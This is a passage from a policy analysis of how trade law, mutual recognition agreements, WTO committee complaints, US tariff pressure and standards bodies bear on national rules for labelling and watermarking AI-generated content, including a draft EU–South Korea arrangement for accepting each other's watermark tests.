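Article 2.4 also does not apply if a panel treats an AI-generated picture delivered from the cloud as a service. It would apply most clearly to California's duty on camera makers, because cameras are goods. That duty starts in 2028, and ISO may have finished its standard for signed metadata by then.

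## Mutual recognition and equivalence

Governments with different rules can reduce companies' compliance costs by accepting work another country has already done. They can accept a foreign laboratory's test report, a foreign rule in place of their own, or any product that may lawfully be sold in the other country. Trade lawyers call all of this mutual recognition, although a government gives up far more control when it accepts a foreign rule than when it accepts a test report.

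### Test reports, rules and goods

Article 6 of the WTO's TBT Agreement requires members to accept the results of each other's conformity assessments "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. The product must still meet the importing country's rule, but it can be tested abroad. For instance, a laboratory in Munich could test a camera's hidden mark against California's requirements.

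The importing government may first ask to discuss whether the foreign laboratories are competent, and it may accept only those that the exporting government has designated. It must count accreditation, an independent check that a laboratory follows international guides, as a sign of competence. The article encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements but does not oblige them to conclude any. Article 7 extends these duties to local governments such as California's, again by requiring the central government to take "reasonable measures" to ensure that they comply.

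Equivalence under Article 2.7 goes further. If the EU accepted South Korea's marking rule as equivalent, a Korean company could follow Korean law alone and ignore the EU's Code of Practice. But members only have to give "positive consideration" to accepting each other's rules, and the importing government decides whether a foreign rule adequately fulfils the objectives of its own. Newer trade agreements have not necessarily strengthened this duty. The UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade* repeats it almost word for word.

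Full recognition of goods is rare. Inside the EU it goes back to a 1979 court case about cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur whose alcohol content was below Germany's legal minimum. The European Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a drink lawfully on sale in France, and that a label stating the alcohol content would protect buyers well enough. A member state can still refuse a product for an overriding reason such as public health. Australia and New Zealand have had a similar arrangement since 1998. Most goods that are legal to sell in one country can be sold in the other, even if the labelling rules differ.

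Both systems rest on close political ties and similar laws. The EU offered Estonia a comparable arrangement shortly before it became a member. The European Community and Estonia's *Protocol to the Europe Agreement* (2003) gives as the reason that Estonian law in the sectors concerned already "substantially corresponds to Community law".

The counterpart for services is Article VII of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services*, which lets a member recognise the education, experience, licences or certificates that a supplier obtained in a particular country, or the requirements it met there. The member can do this by agreement or on its own initiative. If it makes an agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to join or to negotiate a comparable one, and inform the WTO before the talks enter a substantive phase.

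Article VII is an awkward fit for AI marks because it deals with authorising, licensing or certifying suppliers. Neither Article 50 nor California's act requires a company to obtain a licence before offering an image generator. An agreement to accept Korean watermarks might therefore fall outside Article VII, and the general GATS duty to treat all members' services equally well would then apply in full. If a Brazilian company's watermark were just as good, Brazil could demand the same treatment for it.

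### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States mostly covers test results and inspections. Under Article 4, neither side has to accept the other's technical regulations, and recognising them as equivalent would need an express provision in an annex.

Each government proposes laboratories or certification bodies on its own territory. The other government has 60 days to confirm or oppose a proposal, and needs documented evidence to contest a body's competence. If one side later doubts a listed body, a committee for the sector has ten days to settle the matter, then a joint committee has ten more. If neither settles it, that side can have the body suspended. Regulators can still recall a product or ban its import immediately, but must give their reasons within fifteen days.

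Six annexes applied this framework to particular products, with very different results.

| Annex | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Tests and certificates | In operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Tests and certificates on interference between devices | In operation |
| Recreational craft | Tests and certificates for boats | Came into operation |
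| Electrical safety | Approval of European laboratories to certify equipment for American workplaces | Suspended by the EU in 2003 |
| Medical devices | Reports on makers' quality systems, and pre-market reports on some lower-risk devices | Never left the transition period |
| Pharmaceutical manufacturing | Reports on inspections of medicine factories | Stalled, then worked after a new deal in 2017 |

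USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* shows that the committee was listing assessment bodies for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility as early as its third decision. NIST, the US standards agency, still handles American applications in these two sectors. When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the same arrangements with the United States under a separate agreement, according to NIST (2020).

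The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves the private laboratories that certify electrical equipment for workplaces. Under the electrical safety annex, it was supposed to rely on European governments' on-site assessments of European laboratories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) says that OSHA did not do so, that "numerous consultations" had failed to help, and that European companies had lost market access as a result. This is only one side's account, but it points to a weakness in the design, because trade officials had made a promise that OSHA had to keep while remaining responsible for every laboratory it approved.

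Medical devices fared no better. Three years after the agreement took effect, neither side was ready to list any assessment bodies, and the joint committee extended the transition by two years. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a coalition of European and American consumer organisations, called the medical devices annex unacceptable because it moved a regulator's duties to private bodies in another country.

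The annex on medicine factories recovered because the regulators started again with a new deal in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed each EU member state's inspectorate separately, accepting eight in November 2017 and the last in July 2019. The US and the EU now rely on each other's inspections of most medicine factories in their territories, which frees inspectors to visit plants elsewhere.

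A separate 2004 EU–US agreement covers marine equipment such as life jackets. It goes beyond recognising test results and treats the two sides' rules as equivalent for listed products. This was possible because both sides had based those rules on the conventions of the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency.

### Telecoms equipment in the Asia-Pacific

The members of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, adopted their own arrangement for telecoms equipment in 1998. It has two phases, and each economy decides which to join and with which partners. In Phase I, a regulator accepts foreign test reports but still decides whether to approve the equipment. In Phase II, it also accepts certificates from foreign bodies, so the manufacturer can skip local approval.

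American bodies take part in both phases, according to NIST. The United States also has an agreement with Japan on certification bodies and one with Israel on test laboratories, which has been in force since December 2013. A similar scheme for the Americas is not yet operational. NIST considers speed especially valuable in telecoms because the products have short life cycles, so a few months of repeated testing can take up much of a phone's time on the market.

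The European Commission cites estimates that such agreements raise the value of exports by 15–40% and small and medium-sized firms' probability of exporting by up to 50%. Those figures probably overstate the effect, since governments tend to sign agreements where trade is already promising. They also come from products that a laboratory had to test anyway.

Mutual recognition was easier for telecoms equipment than for electrical safety and medical devices, for several reasons. Two competent laboratories should get similar results when they measure radio interference. American and European regulators already let private laboratories at home do much of this work, so they gave up little by accepting foreign ones. Accreditors check the laboratories against a common international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and a mistake usually causes interference rather than injury. The medicines deal shows that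 recognition can also work where mistakes are dangerous, but only after the receiving regulator has satisfied itself about each foreign counterpart.

TACD also objected that mutual recognition ties two regulatory systems together and makes it harder to improve either. Under the 1998 text, each side keeps the right to set its own level of protection, but a regulator may still hesitate to change a test if the change would disrupt an agreement. That would be a serious drawback for AI marks, since attackers keep finding new ways to remove them.

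### No certificate to recognise

An agreement like the one of 1998 would cover almost nothing under Article 50 of the AI Act, because the article does not require a test report or a certificate. The provider marks its output, and a national authority may later assess whether the mark is good enough.

The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 39 allows foreign organisations to carry out third-party assessments as "notified bodies" if the EU has an agreement with their country and they either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A Korean laboratory might one day certify a face-recognition system for the European market this way, but the article gives it no role in checking watermarks.

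Even for high-risk systems, the article has a narrow scope. The most detailed study of these assessments under the TBT Agreement is *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (legal challenges that the EU AI Act poses for the TBT Agreement), which 고 (2026), an official at South Korea's trade ministry, wrote in a personal capacity. It explains that providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess the systems themselves. Notified bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products such as medical devices, which may already need an outside assessment under other EU laws.

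The study mainly argues that the TBT rules assume a product stays the same after a laboratory tests it. An AI system can change after it goes on sale, so the study calls it a "moving target". The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", except for changes that the provider planned in advance and had assessed at the start. If authorities apply this rule loosely, an old certificate may be weak evidence that the current system complies. If they demand a new assessment after every small update, they may breach Article 5.1.2 of the TBT Agreement, which forbids procedures stricter than necessary to give "adequate confidence" that a product complies.

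고 also sees a conflict over trade secrets. A notified body can obtain full access to a system's training data and, where necessary, to the trained model and its parameters. AI companies often keep their algorithms secret because patents are hard to get and require disclosure. Article 5.2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to protect confidential information that foreign companies supply. 고 concludes that the agreement needs a new approach to AI, because its drafters had tangible goods and one-off tests in mind.

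Both problems are milder for watermarks. Most image generators change only when the developer releases a new version, not by continuing to learn from their users, so a laboratory knows when to test again. The laboratory also needs only sample images and access to the detector, not the training data.

The study also raises a possibility more relevant to Article 50, that a supplier's own declaration can be a less restrictive alternative to outside testing if it gives the same assurance. Article 50 already works much like this, so governments would make trade harder than it is now if they introduced compulsory watermark certificates so that they could recognise each other's.

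### What governments could recognise instead

Voluntary tests of marks and detectors come closest to the telecoms model. A company that has not signed the EU's Code has to show that its methods are good enough, possibly to several national authorities. A recognised laboratory could test how often a detector still finds the watermark after compression or a screenshot, and its report could serve as proof in every member state. But there is no common benchmark, and two laboratories can't confirm each other's results if one crops a picture by a tenth and the other by half.

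Lists of trusted certificate issuers would be easier to recognise, because the audits resemble those for ordinary electronic signatures. The EU's law on electronic signatures already provides for agreements to recognise foreign trust services. If Korea audited an issuer in Seoul against security criteria that the EU accepts, the EU could treat that issuer's certificates as reliable evidence of who signed a picture. This would help smaller companies that want an alternative to C2PA's list.

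Governments could also accept each other's identifiers, so that one reference number in a file satisfies several laws. This would save companies little money, since a number costs almost nothing to generate, but it would help investigators. If a fake hotel picture surfaced in Madrid, the Spanish authorities could send its number to their counterparts in Seoul, who would know which company to ask.

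Accepting a foreign visible label would mean treating a foreign rule as equivalent under Article 2.7, and it is the hardest of these to justify. Engineers anywhere can understand a test result, but a label has to make sense to the people who see it. Most Spaniards could not read a notice in Korean. They might understand one built around the letters "AI", which is why the EU's Code prefers the acronym. Accepting foreign labels would bring little benefit in any case, because the EU requires whoever publishes a deep fake to label it, and that person can easily add a local label.

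### What digital trade agreements provide

Several recent agreements on digital trade mention AI, but none of those discussed here requires a government to accept a foreign AI mark.

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024. DEPA's article on AI commits the parties to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible use, taking internationally recognised principles into account. A party that tried and failed would not be in breach. The parties are also to endeavour to recognise each other's data protection trustmarks, which are seals for companies that handle personal data well, and to make their digital identity systems work together. These clauses are a useful model for certificate issuers, but they create no right a company could rely on.

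The EU signed a digital trade agreement with Singapore in May 2025 and finished negotiating one with South Korea that March. Both contain binding rules, such as a ban, with exceptions, on forcing companies to hand over source code. Both also protect the legal validity of electronic signatures, so a European court may not reject a Singaporean signature merely because it is electronic. However, a European platform does not have to trust that signature as proof of a picture's origin. The EU discusses AI with both countries mainly through separate, non-binding digital partnerships.

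Sekine observed in 2024 that the EU was reluctant to put AI governance into its trade agreements while other countries were expanding their rules on it. Sekine urged the EU to change course, arguing that a few governments can discuss details and reach a mutual understanding that large international forums cannot.

The European Parliament has since moved in that direction. Its resolution of 20 May, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), invites the Commission to include cooperation on AI regulation in all future digital trade agreements. Parliament also wants the Commission to use international standards and the TBT rules to keep regulatory differences from becoming unjustified trade barriers. The resolution does not bind the Commission, and regulatory cooperation need not lead to recognition. Parliament wants the AI Act to serve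 as an international benchmark, which suggests that it expects partners to move towards the EU's rules more than it expects the EU to move towards theirs.

### A draft arrangement between the EU and South Korea

South Korea is a promising partner for the EU. It has a labelling law, belongs to DEPA, and already accepts cars that meet certain UN regulations as meeting its own, under a free trade agreement with the EU that has applied since 2011. An arrangement on AI marks could adapt the 1998 text as follows:

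1. The arrangement covers hidden marks in AI-made pictures, audio and video. It leaves out text, whose watermarks are too fragile, and visible labels. Neither side accepts the other's law as a whole.
2. Each side publishes the alterations that a mark must survive and how often a detector must still find it. Each accepts test reports from the other's designated laboratories as proof. Testing is voluntary, and a company may prove compliance in another way.
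3. Laboratories need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. Each side has 60 days to object to a laboratory, with evidence.
4. For the first year, laboratories on both sides test the same files. Recognition begins once their results agree within a set margin.
5. Each side admits certificate issuers that the other has audited against common security criteria. If it withdraws its approval of an issuer, it tells the other side within a day.
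6. An annex matches the metadata entries that each law requires, so that one signed record can satisfy both. Identifiers must not reveal who used the generator.
7. A test report lapses when the company changes its watermark or detector, or when output from a new version of the generator fails an automatic check.
8. Laboratories receive sample files and access to a detector. They may not demand training data or the model itself.
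9. A regulator can act at once against a mark that fails in practice, and gives its reasons within fifteen days. Either side can suspend a laboratory if twenty days of talks do not resolve its doubts.
10. Each side gives 60 days' notice of new rules. A joint committee reviews the tests every year and can replace any that attackers have learned to beat.
11. Any other WTO member can join if its laboratories and issuers meet the same criteria.

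Small companies would gain most. A start-up in Busan could pay for one test at home instead of preparing evidence for several European authorities. Google or OpenAI would gain little, because signatories of the Code already have an accepted way to show compliance. If few companies asked for reports, the laboratories would have little reason to seek accreditation, and the arrangement could end up like the annexes that nobody used.

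A formal EU agreement binds the member states, so their authorities would have to accept the reports. A memorandum between the Commission and a Korean ministry would be quicker to conclude, but a member state's authority could ignore it.

The EU would have to rely on informal means with California, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for agreements with foreign powers. California has already linked its carbon market to Quebec's informally, through parallel regulations and a short agreement. The federal government sued over the link in 2019 and lost in the trial court in 2020. California and the Commission could likewise each decide, under its own law, to accept the same tests. California's legislature would probably have to amend the act, because guidance from the state's attorney general would not protect companies from the other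 public lawyers who can enforce it. The practical gain would be smaller than with Korea, because the EU's Code and California's rules on hidden marks are already similar.

### Why China would be harder

The clause on test reports would achieve little with China, because the Chinese rule prescribes particular metadata entries rather than a level of performance. A laboratory in Berlin could confirm that a C2PA manifest survives editing, but the file would still lack the AIGC field that China requires. China would have to accept a different format as equivalent, which is a more demanding kind of recognition than accepting test reports.

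Mutual trust would also be a problem. European regulators would have to rely on laboratories and certificate issuers under the authority of the Chinese government, which uses AI rules partly to control information. China could object to issuers that answer to American companies or courts. Much smaller doubts between allies hampered the 1998 agreement. With shared identifiers, a request to trace a satirical picture could help Chinese officials find its maker.

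Recognition would not open the Chinese market for generators either. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China may need a security assessment and have to register with the authorities, whatever marks they use. A cheaper watermark test would not help a foreign company that can't obtain this approval.

China does not reject recognition in principle. An arrangement accompanying its 2008 free trade agreement with New Zealand lets approved New Zealand bodies certify electrical equipment to Chinese requirements. But electrical safety is a technical matter where both governments want the same result, and the arrangement did not change China's rules.

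A narrower agreement with China might work. Each side could publish how to read its marks and ask platforms to look for the other's. A Chinese platform would then show the "confirmed" notice for a picture with a valid C2PA manifest, and a European detection tool would report what an AIGC field contains, with a warning if it was unsigned. Neither government would have to trust the other's laboratories, and platforms could still warn users about foreign marks they found unreliable.

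## How governments contest each other's AI rules

A government that objects to another country's AI labelling rules can comment on the draft rules, complain in a WTO committee, start a formal WTO dispute, or bypass the WTO and threaten tariffs. Governments have so far contested AI rules through comments, committee complaints and threats. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) found that no digital trade complaint raised in the WTO's committees had yet led to a formal dispute.

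### Notifying a draft

The draft-regulation notifications required by Article 2.9 of the TBT Agreement appear in ePing, a public database that exporters can also search. Other governments normally get at least 60 days to comment. Lachmann counts more than 61,000 notifications by late 2025, about four times the total in mid-2012. Azevedo estimates that by July 2024 about 500 notifications concerned digital products such as drones, connected devices and medical software.

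Governments sometimes answer comments in writing. For example, the European Union (2026) replied to China's comments on a proposal to amend seven European product laws. Such exchanges take little effort and reach officials who are still working on the text.

The EU notified its draft AI Act on 11 November 2021, almost seven months after the European Commission had proposed it. According to Azevedo, the notice described the draft as limited to "the minimum necessary requirements" and listed the prevention of deceptive practices among its objectives. The draft already required chatbots to identify themselves and deployers to label deep fakes, but EU lawmakers added the requirement for hidden marks later in the negotiations. Governments that relied on the notified text therefore had no chance to comment on that requirement, which now takes more engineering to meet than any other part of Article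 50.

No WTO member seems to have raised a specific trade concern about an AI label. Lachmann, whose data run to summer 2025, discusses only one AI law, the AI Act. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns*, the agenda for the TBT Committee's meeting in March 2024, lists 70 concerns. Several are about labels, including Irish labels on alcohol, Philippine energy labels on washing machines and Thai labels on computers, but none is about labels on AI content. Most AI labelling rules are newer than that agenda, so complaints may still come.

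The two studies also give no sign that China, South Korea, India or the United States notified its labelling rules. This is weaker evidence, since neither study lists every notification and India's rules came after both. A government that regards AI pictures as services could argue that it had nothing to notify, or it could notify without conceding that it had to. Lachmann reports that China once told the committee it had notified a data regulation only "to show good will".

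### China's complaint about the AI Act

A government unhappy with a draft, or with the answer to its comments, can raise a specific trade concern in the TBT Committee, which usually meets three times a year. The WTO's *16-18 November 2022 TBT Committee Meeting Annotated Draft Agenda* (2022) sets out the timetable for that meeting. Members had to submit their concerns 20 days beforehand, and the WTO circulated the list five days later. Both sides could upload their statements in advance. At the meeting, the complaining government speaks first, followed by its supporters. The committee does not vote on who is right. The minutes come out about two months later.

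China raised the AI Act in March 2022, as concern number 736. Its eight initial points included requests that the EU narrow its definition of AI and drop a provision that would let the authorities see an AI system's source code. At later meetings, China also questioned the procedures for assessing AI systems and the size of the fines. The EU defended its text each time.

| China's objection | The EU's answer | The final Act |
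|---|---|---|
| The definition of AI was too broad | It had to cover future technology, and it drew on the OECD's definition | New wording, but still broad |
| Authorities could demand source code | They would need a reasoned request, and only to check high-risk systems | Authorities must also try other tests and documents before asking |
| The assessment procedures raised concerns | Providers would follow the procedures in the relevant product laws | Assessments remain compulsory for high-risk systems |
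| The fines were disproportionate | They followed the model of existing laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation | The maximum rose for banned uses and fell for most other breaches |

Source code and assessment procedures matter mainly for high-risk systems, but the definition and the fines also affect the transparency duties in Article 50. The maximum fine for breaching those duties fell from 4% of worldwide turnover in the draft to 3% in the final Act.

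China could present the changes on source code and fines as partial victories, but there is little evidence that its complaint caused them. Lachmann found that the EU's replies explained the draft without inviting changes to it. Research on another major EU law concluded, as Lachmann does, that trade concerns contribute at most to secondary and technical amendments, while the EU's internal politics decide the rest. European lawmakers, member states and companies all had their own views on source code.

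Trade commitments did influence the AI Act by another route. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. According to *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, the documents contain several requests about the draft from the Commission's trade department to its digital department. The Commission restricted access to source code because of a digital trade agreement. Commission officials citing an existing treaty apparently had more influence than China had in Geneva.

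Governments also discuss each other's laws in bilateral committees, such as those under CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada. The agenda in Global Affairs Canada's *Meeting of the CETA Committee on Trade in Goods* (2022) included the AI Act in the same month that China took the Act to the WTO.

China's concern was no longer on the TBT Committee's agenda in March 2024, a few months before the AI Act became law. The two sides may not have settled it, since a government can also stop raising a concern because it has given up or moved on to a newer law.

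### Who complains about whom

Lachmann built a database of concerns about the intangible side of digital products, such as software, encryption and data. He left out complaints that were only about hardware, test laboratories or a missing notification. He found 47 concerns raised in the TBT Committee up to summer 2025, more than half of them since 2020. Another twelve were raised in other WTO bodies, and about half of those overlapped with the TBT Committee concerns.

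| Member | TBT concerns it raised | TBT concerns about its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 3 |
| China | 21 | 19 |
| EU | 18 | 16 |
| Japan | 17 | 0 |

Several governments can raise the same concern, so the middle column adds up to more than 47. India had to answer three concerns and South Korea two. Smaller developing countries hardly took part, although their exporters face the same foreign rules.

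The count depends on the definition of "digital". The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) counts 80 concerns focused on AI alone, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led initiative on digital trade. That is more than Lachmann's total for all digital concerns, so the WTO must have used a much looser definition. Lachmann's smaller set is more useful for judging how governments treat rules on software and content.

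China raised fourteen of the sixteen concerns about EU rules, and the United States raised the other two. American officials complain loudly about European digital laws, but mostly outside the TBT Committee. The United States seldom has to defend itself there, which Lachmann links to its preference for leaving digital markets to companies. Laws such as California's AI Transparency Act could force it to defend itself more often.

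Governments often make similar complaints about each other's rules. The WTO's June 2023 agenda, *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023), lists China's objection to the EU's draft cybersecurity rules for connected products and the EU's objection to China's Data Security Law. In *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, Feng (2026) reports that China raised concerns at the WTO in May 2026 about a newer EU cybersecurity draft, which would let the EU designate certain countries as cybersecurity concerns. Kanth (2026) reports for Third World Network that China criticized the draft again in the WTO's services council in early June, alleging that the EU was relying on "non-technical risks".

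### Technical dialogue or political ritual

Many of the exchanges in Lachmann's database are repetitive. Between 2017 and November 2025, governments raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times. They raised an older concern about Chinese information security rules 37 times over twelve years. When three such concerns came up at a June 2018 meeting, both sides mostly referred to what they had said at the previous meeting.

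Lachmann attributes this to politics. A government that has spent years on a flagship law, and sees it as part of its standing in the world, will not rewrite it when a rival objects. The AI Act fits this because the EU presents it as proof of a distinctively European approach to technology. China's cybersecurity laws also fit because China regards them as a matter of national security.

Repeating a complaint can still be rational. It costs far less than a legal dispute, shows companies at home that their government is defending them, and prevents other members from treating silence as acceptance. It also makes the other side keep justifying its law in public.

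Azevedo is more hopeful. Through notification, other governments learn what a regulator intends to do and why, and can suggest improvements before the draft becomes law. Exporters also get time to adapt. Azevedo counted 51 concerns against roughly 500 notified digital measures, so about nine in ten measures drew no complaint in the committee. Governments may have resolved some problems privately, but many of those measures may have caused no problems at all. Private exchanges leave little public record, so we can't tell from these counts how common each case was.

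The two accounts are compatible, because Azevedo mainly examines what the procedure allows, while Lachmann studies what governments do with it when a law is politically important. Even Lachmann found cases that went better. China abandoned a cybersecurity measure that other governments had objected to. Complainants repeatedly acknowledged Viet Nam's constructive replies about its cybersecurity rules, and the United States once thanked China for clarifying a technology regulation. Repeated concerns are also less common across the committee as a whole. A WTO monitoring report lists 201 concerns in one review period, of which only eleven were persistent.

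Another advantage of the committee for AI labels is that its members can discuss a rule without first settling whether the TBT Agreement covers it. Governments used to argue more often that a rule fell outside the agreement. South Korea once argued that a standard for wireless internet software belonged under the GATS, and India claimed that national security put its telecoms rules outside the TBT Agreement. Lachmann notes that such objections have become rare and that the concern about the AI Act fits this trend.

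A narrow request about labels would probably achieve more than China's attack on the whole AI Act. If the EU asked only that Chinese platforms accept C2PA manifests alongside the AIGC field, China could agree without weakening its control over online content. A request to abolish the field would challenge that control, and the two sides would probably repeat the same statements three times a year without agreeing.

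### Appeals into the void

Complaints in the TBT Committee sometimes lead to litigation. Of the 57 disputes that have involved the TBT Agreement, Lachmann counts eleven that produced findings under it. Governments discussed all eleven disputed measures in the committee, although in one case only after the dispute had begun.

A government that won such a case today might not be able to enforce the ruling, because the Appellate Body still cannot hear appeals. It should have seven members and needs three for each appeal, but the United States began blocking new appointments in 2017, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers and imposed obligations that governments had never accepted.

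The WTO's members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the losing government can block the report by appealing, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The appeal also stops the winner from getting the WTO's permission to retaliate. The threat of retaliation helped to end the American meat labels. The United States appealed into the void in the dispute over Hong Kong's origin labels, and the EU did so in a 2020 case that Russia had brought over anti-dumping duties.

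In 2020 the EU, China and other members created a substitute for the WTO's appeals body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which the United States has not joined. It relies on an article in the WTO's dispute rules that lets governments settle a case by arbitration. If one side appeals, three arbitrators from a standing pool review the panel's report and aim to finish within 90 days. The parties agree in advance to accept the result. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask the WTO for permission to retaliate, as in other disputes.

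The interim arrangement has already produced a ruling between the EU and China. Chinese courts had forbidden owners of telecoms patents to pursue lawsuits in other countries and threatened them with daily fines. The EU complained, lost most of its case before the panel, and appealed under the arrangement. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled in its favour on the main points.

| Dispute between | Who has joined the interim arrangement | Can the loser block the ruling? |
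|---|---|---|
| EU and China | Both | No |
| EU and United States | EU only | Yes, by appealing into the void |
| China and United States | China only | Yes, by appealing into the void |

Only a dispute between the EU and China can be relied on to end in a binding ruling, whether it is a European complaint about China's metadata field or a Chinese complaint about Article 50. In the other two pairings, a panel report would become binding only if the loser did not appeal, or if both governments agreed on another arrangement for their case.

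Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate if it wins before a WTO panel and the other government appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. If this happened in a dispute over California's act, the EU could raise tariffs on American goods without the WTO's permission. The United States would almost certainly dispute the legality of this, and it could respond with tariffs of its own.

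Even the EU and China have reasons to avoid a case about AI labels. Lachmann suggests that governments hesitate to have a measure declared illegal when they may want to use a similar one. Both governments require hidden marks in AI output, so if China persuaded the arbitrators that the EU's marking duty was unnecessary, the EU could use the same reasoning against China's. The complainant would also risk a ruling that AI output is not a product, which would make later rules harder to challenge under the TBT Agreement.

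### American pressure outside the WTO

The United States has helped to disable the WTO's court, but it can contest foreign AI rules in other ways. The US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes an annual report on foreign trade barriers, and the 2026 edition lists the AI Act. The USTR compiles the report partly from complaints by American companies. An entry does not establish that a law breaks WTO rules, but other governments read the report as a guide to what the United States will demand in negotiations.

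Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose tariffs or restrict services if it finds that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. The USTR can open an investigation on its own initiative or after a petition. It asks the foreign government for consultations, collects public comments and normally decides within a year. A practice can be "unreasonable" even if it breaks no trade agreement, so the United States could punish the EU for a labelling rule that a WTO panel would uphold.

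The United States has used Section 301 against digital policies before. It investigated France's tax on large digital companies in 2019, found it discriminatory and announced tariffs on French goods, but suspended them before they took effect. In July 2025 it began an investigation of Brazil that covers digital trade among other subjects. In December 2025 the USTR threatened to respond to the EU's digital rules with fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, among the possible targets.

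Tariffs of this kind can themselves break WTO law, because members have promised not to exceed certain tariff rates and to take their complaints to the WTO. In 2020 a panel found that American Section 301 tariffs on China broke WTO rules. The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear the case, so the ruling has not become binding. The EU could respond to similar tariffs under its 2023 anti-coercion law, which allows it to restrict trade, investment and access to public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policies.

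### Digital clauses in American trade deals

In 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on most US trading partners and offered lower rates to those that made concessions. Several of the resulting deals limit digital regulation. The agreement Malaysia signed in October 2025 restricts its power to demand source code from American companies as a condition of doing business. In a joint document the following month, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

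A ban on governments demanding source code would hardly affect AI labels. A regulator can test whether a watermark survives a screenshot by running the detector on the screenshot, without seeing the code for the detector or the watermarking program. The ban would matter more if the regulator wanted to inspect the software because it suspected that a company had deliberately built a weak watermark.

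South Korea's promise could have a greater effect. Its AI Basic Act requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative, and American companies could call that discriminatory. If South Korea responded by excusing only American companies from a labelling duty, other WTO members could complain that it was favouring one foreign country over the rest.

The EU conceded less in its joint statement with the United States of 21 August 2025. Both sides committed to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not charge network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. The statement does not mention the AI Act or specify which barriers are unjustified. It is a political commitment, not a binding treaty.

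The disagreement resumed within days, when President Trump threatened on 25 August to place new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity in its territory.

The US Supreme Court weakened the American position in February 2026, when it ruled that the emergency law behind many of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. The United States can still threaten tariffs under Section 301, a separate law. But those tariffs require an investigation that takes time and has to produce findings, which makes it harder to announce one quickly in response to a foreign regulation.

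### Unfair burden or legitimate regulation

The United States complains that European rules mostly burden American companies. These companies offer many of the most popular AI generators, so they do much of the work of marking content. They also face fines based on their worldwide turnover. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

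The EU replies that its rules apply to every company that serves Europeans. Mistral has to mark its images just as OpenAI does. On Article 50, the EU has the stronger argument about discrimination, because the marking duty has no size threshold that spares European companies and a fine based on turnover is proportionate to the size of the business. Many of the affected companies are American mostly because American companies have been successful.

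The American argument about cost is stronger, since the EU's Code calls for more than one hidden mark. But California imposes similar duties, so it is difficult to present the European rules as a peculiarly foreign burden. The Trump administration's position is consistent, though, since it has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI.

Consumer groups worry that trade negotiators will bargain away protections that elected legislators have adopted. In a 2021 study for vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, Irion warned that bans on demanding source code could make it harder to hold AI systems to account. The Commission documents that Irion later obtained show that a trade commitment did narrow the AI Act, which supports part of this concern. The risk is smaller for labels, which people can check without access to the source code.

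It is hard to tell how much American pressure has changed European AI law. The Digital Omnibus postponed the marking duty for existing generators. American officials had long called for looser rules, but so had many European companies. In July 2025, more than forty chief executives, including the head of Airbus, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years. The rest of Article 50 took effect on schedule in August 2026, a year after Trump's threat.

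## Whether standards bodies can bring the rules together

Governments that cannot change each other's AI rules through complaints or tariffs might still agree on common standards. Their chances depend on which part of the rules they try to harmonise, because engineers can settle technical details, such as how a picture file stores a signature, but only legislators can decide policy questions, such as whether a satirical video needs a label.

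### Five layers of a label

The metadata format is the easiest layer to harmonise, but C2PA's members, the national bodies in ISO and China's cyberspace regulator would all have to agree on it. C2PA wants companies everywhere to use its format, which already works with most common files. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists JPEG and PNG images, MP4 video, MP3 audio, PDFs and Office documents among them. The EU and California let companies use this format, but China requires its own AIGC field.

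Both sides could keep their formats and publish a table that matches the seven AIGC entries to entries in a C2PA manifest, so that software could read either format. ISO would be a natural place to do this, since it has already drafted its own version of the C2PA text.

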